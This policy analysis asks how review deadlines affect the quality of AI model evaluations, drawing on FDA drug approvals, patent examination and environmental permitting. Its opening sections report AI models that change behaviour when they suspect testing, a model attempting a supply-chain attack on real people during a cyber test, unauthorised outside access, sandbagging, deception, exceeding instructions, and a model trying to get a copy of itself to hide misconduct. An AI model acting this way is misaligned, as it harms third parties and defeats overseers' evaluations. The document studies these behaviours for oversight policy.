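A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Running the same test for longer doesn't solve this, and may only produce more examples of how the model behaves when it suspects it is being observed. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the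 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. Extra time is therefore useful if evaluators spend it making their tests more realistic.

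A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, which is harder to measure. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of automated behaviour tests using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and 43% scored 6 or higher, meaning the investigator had linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

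During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Their investigation was published on 23 October, about three months after the incident. Some of that time went into writing, but the delay suggests that a reviewer could need most of a 90-day period to understand a single worrying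 result.

More time also helps less if evaluators spend it on a version that the developer then changes. METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer can reduce this problem by giving evaluators the final version for the last few days. That is enough time to repeat automated tests but not weeks of expert attacks, so evaluators would have to choose which findings to check again.

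Evaluators may also lack the access they need to understand a model's behavior. Many models write out their reasoning, which can reveal cheating or "sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). METR looked at 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with visible reasoning. An AI monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and METR staff judged all seven to be false alarms, but the sample was too small for METR to draw a confident conclusion. Evaluators with the model's weights could also study its internal activity, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2. More time with ordinary API access wouldn't let them do this.

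Only the developer can answer some questions. On 5 November METR asked OpenAI, among other things, whether training had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an incentive to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later, more than a third of the way through the two-week evaluation, and METR had to take the answers on trust.

### What AI agents can speed up

AI agents are already taking over much of the reading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour in its own models.

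Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. Reading those at a minute each would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, about 77 years. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

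An earlier, faster search had missed one of the four incidents. In July, Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in the overlooked transcripts. Reviewers on a deadline could make the same mistake, because an AI search can look complete when part of the evidence is missing.

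AI monitors also make mistakes when they have the right transcripts. METR's monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had caught 95% of known cheating in an earlier trial but only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. A monitor might even cooperate with the model it is checking. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. People therefore need to read at least a sample of the transcripts the monitor has cleared, which takes up part of the review period.

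Agents could also help write new tests and look for jailbreaks, which would save experts some time. They do much less to shorten a trial with human participants, and they cannot make a developer answer questions sooner.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can change a release date even without a government reviewer. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

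*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer in a hurry will sometimes stop when its own tests go badly, but weaker evidence that a government review would have had the same result. OpenAI's staff could study the model during training and in use inside the company, and they could delay the release for as long as they wanted. Reviewers under the executive order would have had at most 30 days and no power to delay the launch.

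The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new version.

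## Do reviewers miss more when a deadline is near?

Reviewers seem to miss more when they are short of time. The clearest evidence comes from American patent examiners, who grant more patents, and weaker ones, when they get fewer hours for each application. Studies of drug approval suggest the same, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has disputed them. A legislator can't work out from this evidence how many days an AI review should last, because that depends on how fast testers find flaws, how much harm a missed flaw would do and what is lost with each day of delay.

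### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, testers take 20 working days on average to find it, with a constant chance of about one in 20 on each day until they do. The chance that they have found it by working day t is then 1 − e^(−t/20), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to four review lengths from the American debate.

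| Calendar days | Working days | Chance of finding a flaw that exists | Chance that a flaw remains if testers find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 21 | 65% | 3.7% |
| 45 | 32 | 80% | 2.2% |
| 90 | 64 | 96% | 0.5% |

Each extra day of review adds less to the chance of finding the flaw than the day before. The first ten working days give a 39% chance, while the last 32 days of a 90-day review add only 16 percentage points.

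The last column comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. When testers find nothing, a flaw becomes less likely, because a flawed model would probably have failed a test by then. After t days without a discovery, the chance of a flaw is 0.1e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−t/20)). The top of the fraction is the chance that a flaw exists and testers have not found it, and the bottom adds the 90% chance that there was never a flaw.

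This leads to a rule for when to stop. The chance that one more day of testing will find a flaw is the current chance that a flaw exists, multiplied by 1/20. Multiplying again by the harm that a discovery would avert gives the expected benefit of that day. Testers should continue while

(current chance of a flaw) × (1/20) × (harm averted) > cost of one day's delay.

Every day without a discovery lowers the left-hand side. Once it falls below the cost of delay, it stays below it, so testers should stop on the first day this happens.

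If a missed flaw would do as much harm as 500 days of delay, testing is worthwhile until the chance of a flaw falls to 4% (20 ÷ 500), near day 20. If it would do as much harm as 2,000 days of delay, the threshold is 1%, and testers should stop near day 48. At $10 million per day of delay, those harms equal $5 billion and $20 billion. A harm equal to less than 200 days of delay would not justify any testing.

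A 14-day limit is about right if the harm from a missed flaw equals 320 days of delay, and a 90-day limit is about right if it equals 4,400 days. People who agree about how testing works may therefore want very different deadlines because they disagree about how bad a missed flaw would be.

A fixed deadline does the most damage when the early evidence is worrying. Suppose the developer's documents raise the initial chance of a flaw to 30%. If the harm equals 500 days of delay, testers should now keep testing until about day 47. If they have to stop on day 21, the chance of a flaw is still 13%, more than three times the level that justifies stopping.

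Extra staff can make up for some lost time. If a larger team found flaws twice as fast, a 30-day review would have an 88% chance of finding one, better than a 45-day review at the original pace. But the formula overstates how much long reviews find, because some flaws may never appear in testing if the model recognises tests. If half of all dangerous flaws never appeared in testing, a 30-day review would find about a third of them and a 90-day review just under half.

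The example also assumes that testers work as carefully on the last day as on the first. Real officials may rush the end of a review to meet the deadline, and American drug approval is one place to check whether they do.

### The drug deadlines of 1992

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the agency promised quicker decisions in return for company fees towards the cost of review. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) describe the targets in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*. By 1997 the FDA had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. It had six months for priority drugs, which either treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing products. A second law then phased in a 10-month target for standard drugs.

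If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers. But a drug whose review was already late could no longer count towards the 90%. Officials therefore had a strong reason to finish reviewing a standard drug in the twelfth month and much less reason to hurry in the thirteenth.

The first evidence on safety appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his co-authors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved close to the deadline had a 14% chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 3% for other drugs. A severe problem meant the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

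The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, a comparison with "other drugs" compares typical approvals with a small and perhaps unusual remainder. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later* quoted Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, as saying the FDA "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

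In July Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that he admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" in its own records. The new rates were 15% for 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% for 226 others, which reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups could change the result considerably.

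In a larger 2012 analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still awaiting approval. Under the six-month deadline, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped almost twelvefold. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

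For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to 10. It is hard to see what else could have moved the peak, although the drop right after the tenth month was small enough to be due to chance.

They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval, comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the rest. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

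The direction of these results is clearer than their size. Given the standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near the deadline also had more safety alerts. Makers of these drugs were somewhat more likely to stop selling particular forms of them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Hurried officials may skimp on the work that comes last. Near the end of a review, the FDA settles the label, which tells doctors the dose and the dangers, and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs were less likely to go before an expert committee after the deadlines took effect. Committee review seemed rarer still for drugs approved close to the deadline,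 but the difference was significant in only one of their two statistical models.

This could explain how a rushed review does harm even when approval is the right decision. A useful drug becomes dangerous if its label recommends too high a dose or omits a harmful interaction with another medicine.

### Could hard cases explain the pattern?

Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them may be decided near the deadline. They may also cause more trouble later, however carefully officials examine them. In that case, the deadline would not be the cause of the missed dangers.

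In their 2007 paper, Carpenter and colleagues reported a substantial difference in risk between drugs approved just before a deadline and those approved just after it. Difficulty alone would not normally produce a break at that exact point, since it should make the risk rise gradually with the length of the review and keep rising after the deadline. But officials choose which reviews to let run past the deadline, so the two groups of drugs may differ in other ways.

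The 2012 analysis controlled for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for it already existed, the company's experience, the year and whether the drug had priority status. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, and the link between near-deadline approval and safety problems largely held. But matching can only remove recorded differences. A reviewer might, for example, spend months on a drug because of a private doubt that never appears in the data.

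A separate analysis of new medicines found 1.9 times as many later safety events among those approved near the deadline. Medicines that took less than 200 days to review had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Easy cases probably finish early, so harder cases likely account for part of the increase near the deadline. The good record of the quick reviews also suggests that a short review is dangerous only when the reviewer needs more time.

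FDA staff have found no deadline effect in their own database. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, examined 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards and found no significant link between the timing of the review and later black-box warnings or withdrawals. Only 30 drugs received new warnings and 11 were withdrawn, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also leaves out the first five years of deadlines, when the agency may still have been learning to work with them.

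Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive a new black-box warning. These drugs have the shortest deadline, but they also treat more serious conditions, for which "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable", according to the study as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Simply comparing six-month reviews with ten-month reviews would therefore exaggerate the harm done by speed. This difference between the drugs is unlikely to explain the 2012 results, because Carpenter and colleagues allowed for priority status and found similar effects on warnings, withdrawals and alerts in both kinds of review.

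The FDA staff concluded that officials might not have been able to foresee the later problems from the data they had. If that is right, another month spent reviewing the same documents would have made little difference. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after many people have taken a drug.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is compatible with a deadline effect, because the law brought money as well as time limits. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra staff could have improved most reviews while the rushed ones got worse, leaving the average about the same.

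Both sides had a stake in the argument. Clark Nardinelli, an author of both papers, was the FDA economist who wrote the agency's 2008 reply to Carpenter, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work.

### Surges before the holidays

Some of the best evidence against the hard-cases explanation comes from approval patterns unrelated to legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64% of them in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

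Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its drug regulators on what they approve by the end of December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September. The researchers think officials simply want to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same diseases approved in the same years. The European result is statistically strong, but the American one is significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports.

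Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues checked for this effect using American data on how widely each drug was used, and the pattern remained.

A difficult application can reach its tenth month at any time of year, so there is no obvious reason for hard cases to collect in December. Drugs approved in December had not been under review for unusually long, which suggests that regulators were not saving up hard cases. These drugs were also no more likely to have a new kind of chemical structure or to act on a new target in the body.

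In the American data, drugs that the FDA approved in December had more adverse effects than others, but drugs whose deadlines fell in December did not. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that companies time their riskiest applications to fall due when officials are busiest.

The effect was also larger in years when December had a bigger share of approvals. In the United States, a share nine percentage points higher was associated with about 10% more reported adverse effects per drug approved that month. This suggests that workload matters as well as the date, although Cohen and colleagues could not see how many applications regulators rejected.

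They also considered why hurried officials approve drugs when they could reject them just as quickly. Politicians and the press count approvals, and a rejected company complains at once. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase would add roughly 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% would involve a death.

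This is a rough guide at best. A report shows only that someone suspected the drug caused the death, and many real reactions go unreported. The calculation also leaves out the patients the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rush did more harm than good overall, since regulators may be too cautious the rest of the time.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Researchers can compare how the same patent examiner works with more time and with less. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications that the US Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. A US examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application. With each promotion to a higher pay grade, the office allows the examiner 10 to 15% less time per application.

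Examiners' hours per application fell by about half as they moved from the lowest grade in the comparison to the highest, and the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine evidence from several sources.

The lost time probably caused the extra grants. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves, so differences between strict and lenient people cannot explain the result. Some promotions raised pay without cutting the hours, and examiners reached each grade after different lengths of service, which helps separate the effect of lost time from that of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a specialist group, so there is little reason to think that senior examiners get better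 inventions.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. After examiners received promotions that cut their hours, the inventions they approved were less likely to also win patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

The mistakes are mostly patents that should have been refused, because an American examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse a patent must grant it. Applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by rushed examiners, according to a review of this research in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The same review cites a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that more examination time would cost $660 million a year but save over $900 million in legal and application costs.

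These examiners have a limited number of hours per case, which they can average over several cases, but no fixed date by which each case must end. The study therefore measures the effect of having less time, whether or not a deadline is close. It is stronger evidence than the drug studies that less time means more missed problems.

### What faster drug approval gained

Patients who wait for a useful drug also suffer, and some die. Economists estimated in 2008 that the American user-fee laws had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients quicker access to drugs. They put the years lost at no more than about 56,000. For that upper limit, they blamed the laws for every drug that companies submitted under them and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that none of these drugs had helped anyone.

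The laws were a clear success on those figures, but the estimate of the harm relied on voluntary reports to the FDA. For some kinds of drug, such systems miss 94% of adverse reactions. The maker of Vioxx, an arthritis drug, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The voluntary reports suggested that it had caused 1,349 deaths, while an estimate based on patient records from a Californian health plan suggested between 38,720 and 61,600.

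If each death took away 16.2 years of life, as the economists assumed, the lower death toll amounts to about 627,000 lost years, twice their highest estimate of the benefits. Whether the user-fee laws did more good than harm may therefore depend on a single drug. An FDA official dismissed the higher death toll because it came from a mathematical model built on assumptions. No one knows whether the FDA would have refused Vioxx, or given it a stronger warning, if the review had taken longer.

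These totals measure the whole bargain, including the extra staff, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the bargain could have been worthwhile even if officials missed more dangers near the deadline.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

A drug company finishes its main trials before it applies, so the FDA spends the review period judging evidence that already exists. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the review. A shorter review allows fewer experiments and less time to think about the results, so a tight deadline could do more harm in AI than in medicine. For the same reason, AI testers have more to gain from extra time, provided they can run new tests and don't just repeat the old ones.

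The rush to approve drugs before a deadline may not carry over to AI review. The FDA could lose money if it was late, and it had to reach a decision. Under Executive Order 14409, American testers face no penalty for an unfinished review and do not grant approval. They are more likely to run out of time than to pass a model hastily on the last day.

The testers are closer to patent examiners, because the model is deployed unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Even if they find one, they can only try to persuade the developer. If they find a serious flaw, repairing the model may use up the time that a short deadline saved.

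AI probably has a problem similar to the one with drug labels. Shortly before a release, a developer has to settle the model's safeguards and write up its test results. If outside testers report on the final day, the developer has little time to change either, even if the tests were thorough.

The December surges also suggest that a review may suffer when several models arrive together. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Cohen and colleagues propose limiting how many drugs a regulator may approve in one month, but AI testers can't spread out their work like this because developers choose the release dates. They also propose that drugs approved in a busy period be re-examined before they go on sale. An AI reviewer without the power to delay a release could re-examine a model only after it was released, which would be of little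 use once the weights were public.

Congress gave the FDA more staff along with its deadlines, which may be partly why safety held up on average. In the worked example, doubling the speed of testing helped more than lengthening the review from 30 days to 45. A deadline for AI reviewers without extra testers or computing power would be harsher than the FDA's.

The effect of deadlines on AI review will be hard to measure directly. Researchers would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Carpenter's corrected figures (15% against 5%). CAISI had completed only a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the models changed so much over that time that many would not be comparable.

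## What have deadlines done to infrastructure permitting?

American environmental reviews became much faster between 2019 and 2024, but more than half of the improvement came before Congress wrote deadlines into law in 2023. In 2025 the government went further and approved some mines after reviews of 28 days or less, although officials had done part of the work years earlier. Agencies record how long reviews take but seldom check how good they are, so we know little about how the extra speed has affected their quality.

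### What NEPA requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. Most projects need little study. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews ended in a "categorical exclusion", which agencies use for types of action that normally do no significant harm. If the effects are uncertain or probably minor, the agency writes an environmental assessment. If they are likely to be significant, it publishes a notice of intent and then writes a full environmental impact statement. The agency may still approve a harmful project, as long as it has considered the harm.

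In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. An agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that oversees NEPA. If the agency is late, the applicant can ask a court to set a new date, but the law doesn't treat the project as approved by default.

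Federal regulations already set the same two-year and one-year limits, according to *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, a summary by the consultancy ICF, but the clock started at a different point. The new law starts it at the earliest of several events, such as the day the agency tells the applicant that its application is complete.

### Review times before and after 2023

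The table shows how long agencies took from the notice of intent to the final impact statement. The figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

| Year of final statement | Finished within two years | Median time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
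| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

The median time to complete an environmental impact statement fell by 1.4 years, but 0.8 years of that drop had occurred by 2022, the last full year before the new law. The share of statements that agencies finished within two years was no higher in 2024 than in 2022.

A typical statement from 2024 began in 2022, so these figures can't show much about the 2023 deadline. The table includes reviews that began after the law took effect in June 2023 only if the agency finished them in under 19 months, so it leaves out the slower ones. The Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged that it did not yet have the data to measure the deadline's effect. It suggested following every review that began in a given year, including those still unfinished.

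Other changes may explain much of the fall. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) gives part of the credit to $1 billion for staff and technology. The mix of projects also affects the median. Zapatka and Landau found that impact statements for solar projects took a median of 21 months, compared with 33 months for all the low-carbon projects in their data. If agencies review more solar farms, the median falls even if nobody works faster. The council did not separate its figures by type of project or subtract periods when work had stopped.

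There is less evidence for the period since 2024. Ted Boling, a lawyer who spent decades working on permitting in government, said officials had not released enough data to show whether the whole process was faster, according to *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026). Alex Herrgott, who heads an institute that helps companies obtain permits, said developers told him they were reaching the draft stage 30 to 50% sooner. The developers have an interest in the policy, but they are in a good position to notice a change.

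The most precise figures are for gas pipelines. Under President Biden, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took 178 days to approve a pipeline after its staff had finished the environmental documents. Under President Trump, through December 2025, it took 102 days. All of the time saved came after the environmental review, so the commission could have saved it without studying the pipelines less carefully. AI reviewers might also be able to save time between the last test and the report to the developer.

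### Work before the clock starts

The official figures leave out work that companies do before a review formally begins. Herrgott told Soraghan that agencies used to make applicants spend months on studies, such as comparisons with less damaging alternatives, before accepting an application as complete. He called this a "starting block loophole" because it hid the true length of the process. He did not object to the studies but wanted agencies to carry them out during the public review. He said agencies had stopped the practice under Trump but gave no figures.

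The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would set time limits for this earlier stage. Agencies would have 60 days to accept an application or say what was missing, and 60 more to decide what level of review it needed, according to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*.

Doing work early can also save time legitimately, when several projects share that work. An agency can write one broad impact statement about solar power across a region, for example, and then a shorter one for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that the shorter statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The broad statements took a median of 914 days. Based on those medians, the approach saves time overall once two projects have used the same broad statement, but the samples were small and the times varied widely.

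METR's two-week review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which built on its longer evaluation of GPT-5, saved time in much the same way.

### Why reviews run late

Agencies reported 153 late assessments and two late impact statements between June 2023 and June 2025. The first impact statements begun under the new law came due only as the count ended, so the low number of late statements doesn't show that agencies were good at meeting the two-year limit. Both late statements were begun before the law, one of them in 2005. Agencies also chose whether to send their figures to the council. One review on the list, in New York, was not due until July 2026.

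The agencies' explanations, which the Council on Environmental Quality published with the figures, mostly describe problems that a deadline can't solve. The Forest Service blamed a lack of staff for 10 of its 22 late assessments. An air force base in California had lost half its natural resources staff and could not easily replace them during a hiring freeze. The Army Corps of Engineers gave an identical explanation for 15 of its 85 late assessments, saying that internal delay "potentially included such factors as large workload". The word "potentially" suggests that the Corps had not looked closely at each case.

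Many of the other delays began with applicants. A federal health agency was waiting for documents or replies from the grant recipient in all nine of its late reviews. Five housing projects missed the one-year deadline even though officials spent at most seven months on each. The applicants had taken six to eight and a half months to send their final applications.

Reviews also stalled while one agency waited for another. Many needed a consultation about endangered species or historic sites, or a state water quality certificate. A runway project was waiting for the national fisheries service, which had a backlog after one official retired. Running reviews side by side can help more than a shorter deadline. Herrgott said one project saved eight months because two agencies studied its effects on salmon at the same time.

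Some delays were political. In 2024 the Energy Department paused its reviews of certain gas exports to do a wider study, and in 2025 an executive order held up reviews of a solar project and a wind project.

Officials could also get around the deadline. The Corps missed a December 2024 deadline for a sand-mining project on the Mississippi, then in May 2025 extended it to the end of 2026. It also missed its deadline for a hydrogen plant in Louisiana. That project came back as a new submission five months later with a new deadline of April 2026, so its review could last 29 months and still meet a one-year limit.

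AI reviewers also have to wait for developers' answers, and they are short of skilled testers. A rule that pauses the deadline while a developer owes an answer would deal with the waiting, but only recruitment and training would deal with the shortage.

### What delay costs

Delay is expensive even when the review is worthwhile. Suppose a new power line would bring benefits worth $1 billion, valued on the day it opens. At a discount rate of 5% a year, opening a year late costs 1 − 1/1.05 of that value, or about $48 million. This example leaves out rising construction costs and any extra pollution from old power stations during the delay.

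The same calculation gives a different result for AI, because a delay only postpones a power line's benefits but permanently reduces a model's sales. If a model would sell steadily for 12 months until its replacement arrives on a fixed date, a one-month delay loses a twelfth of its sales, or about 8%.

A shorter review saves this money only if the review is holding the project up. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that about 60% of wind and solar projects in one sample finished their impact statements within two years, and it also found long delays outside the review. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports strong regulation, reviewed earlier research and concluded that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Financing and supply chain problems can delay a project just as long.

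We would therefore overstate the benefits of a deadline if we blamed the review for all of a project's delays. For AI, a review delays a release only by the time a developer waits after finishing its own tests and preparations. A review that runs alongside that work may add very little delay.

### Shorter documents and the quality of reviews

The 2023 law also limited assessments to 75 pages and impact statements to 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of energy-related impact statements fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law, and that 35% still had more than 300 pages. Assessments stayed about the same length, probably because most were already within the limit.

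The full documents may not have become shorter, since the limits don't apply to appendices and Zapatka and Landau didn't count them. ICF had predicted that specialists would move long technical analyses into appendices. It thought this might suit most readers, who are unlikely to read a long document.

Agencies have a reason to keep the detail somewhere, because an agency that cuts an analysis to save pages may have less to show a judge if it is sued. The risk of lawsuits was a major cause of the growth in impact statements, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*.

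A review's page count and duration don't show whether it found the important problems. Official monitoring concentrates on time. The Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026), for example, tells Congress how well agencies keep to their permitting timetables and whether they post the required information.

Court results are only a rough measure of a review's quality, because judges mainly check whether an agency considered a problem, not whether its forecast came true. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reported that agencies which spent longer preparing their documents tended to win more in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit, though its projects may attract more opponents for reasons unrelated to speed.

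A better test would compare the effects officials predicted with what happened after construction. Researchers can do something similar for drugs by counting later warnings and withdrawals. AI reviewers could record what they expect from each model and compare it with the incidents that follow its release.

### Reviews in 14 and 28 days

In April 2025 the Department of the Interior (2025) announced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects, after President Trump had declared a national energy emergency. The department planned to finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and full impact statements in about 28. The procedures cover coal, oil, gas, uranium and geothermal energy, among others, but the department's list omits wind and solar power.

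Much of the time saved comes from consulting fewer people for shorter periods. The Interior Department can finish an assessment without asking for public comment. For an impact statement, it normally allows about ten days for comments and publishes no draft. Tribes and historic preservation officials have seven days to respond. The department did not ask for public comment on the procedures themselves, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

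The 28-day limit applies only if Interior is the sole federal agency involved, according to Perkins Coie's *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities To Approve Uranium Mine* (2025). A project that needs permits from other agencies will probably take longer.

The first approval went to Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. Interior's Bureau of Land Management approved it on 23 May 2025, 11 days after accepting it for the fast procedure. The bureau had written to tribes on 13 May and asked for comments by 20 May. Representatives of five tribes raised concerns about water, uranium contamination, transport and the emergency procedure itself. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the bureau didn't explain in its decision record how far it responded to these concerns.

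Velvet-Wood was a fairly easy case. Officials had approved the original mine in 1981, and 25 of the 28 acres the new work would disturb had already been disturbed.

Interior took 28 days to complete the full impact statement required for Wyoming's Black Butte coal mine, Northey (2025) reported in *Interior fast-tracks approval of Wyoming coal mine*. The public had ten days to comment and sent seven letters and emails. The department finalised the impact statement and its decision together, so nobody outside government could point out a mistake in the analysis before the decision.

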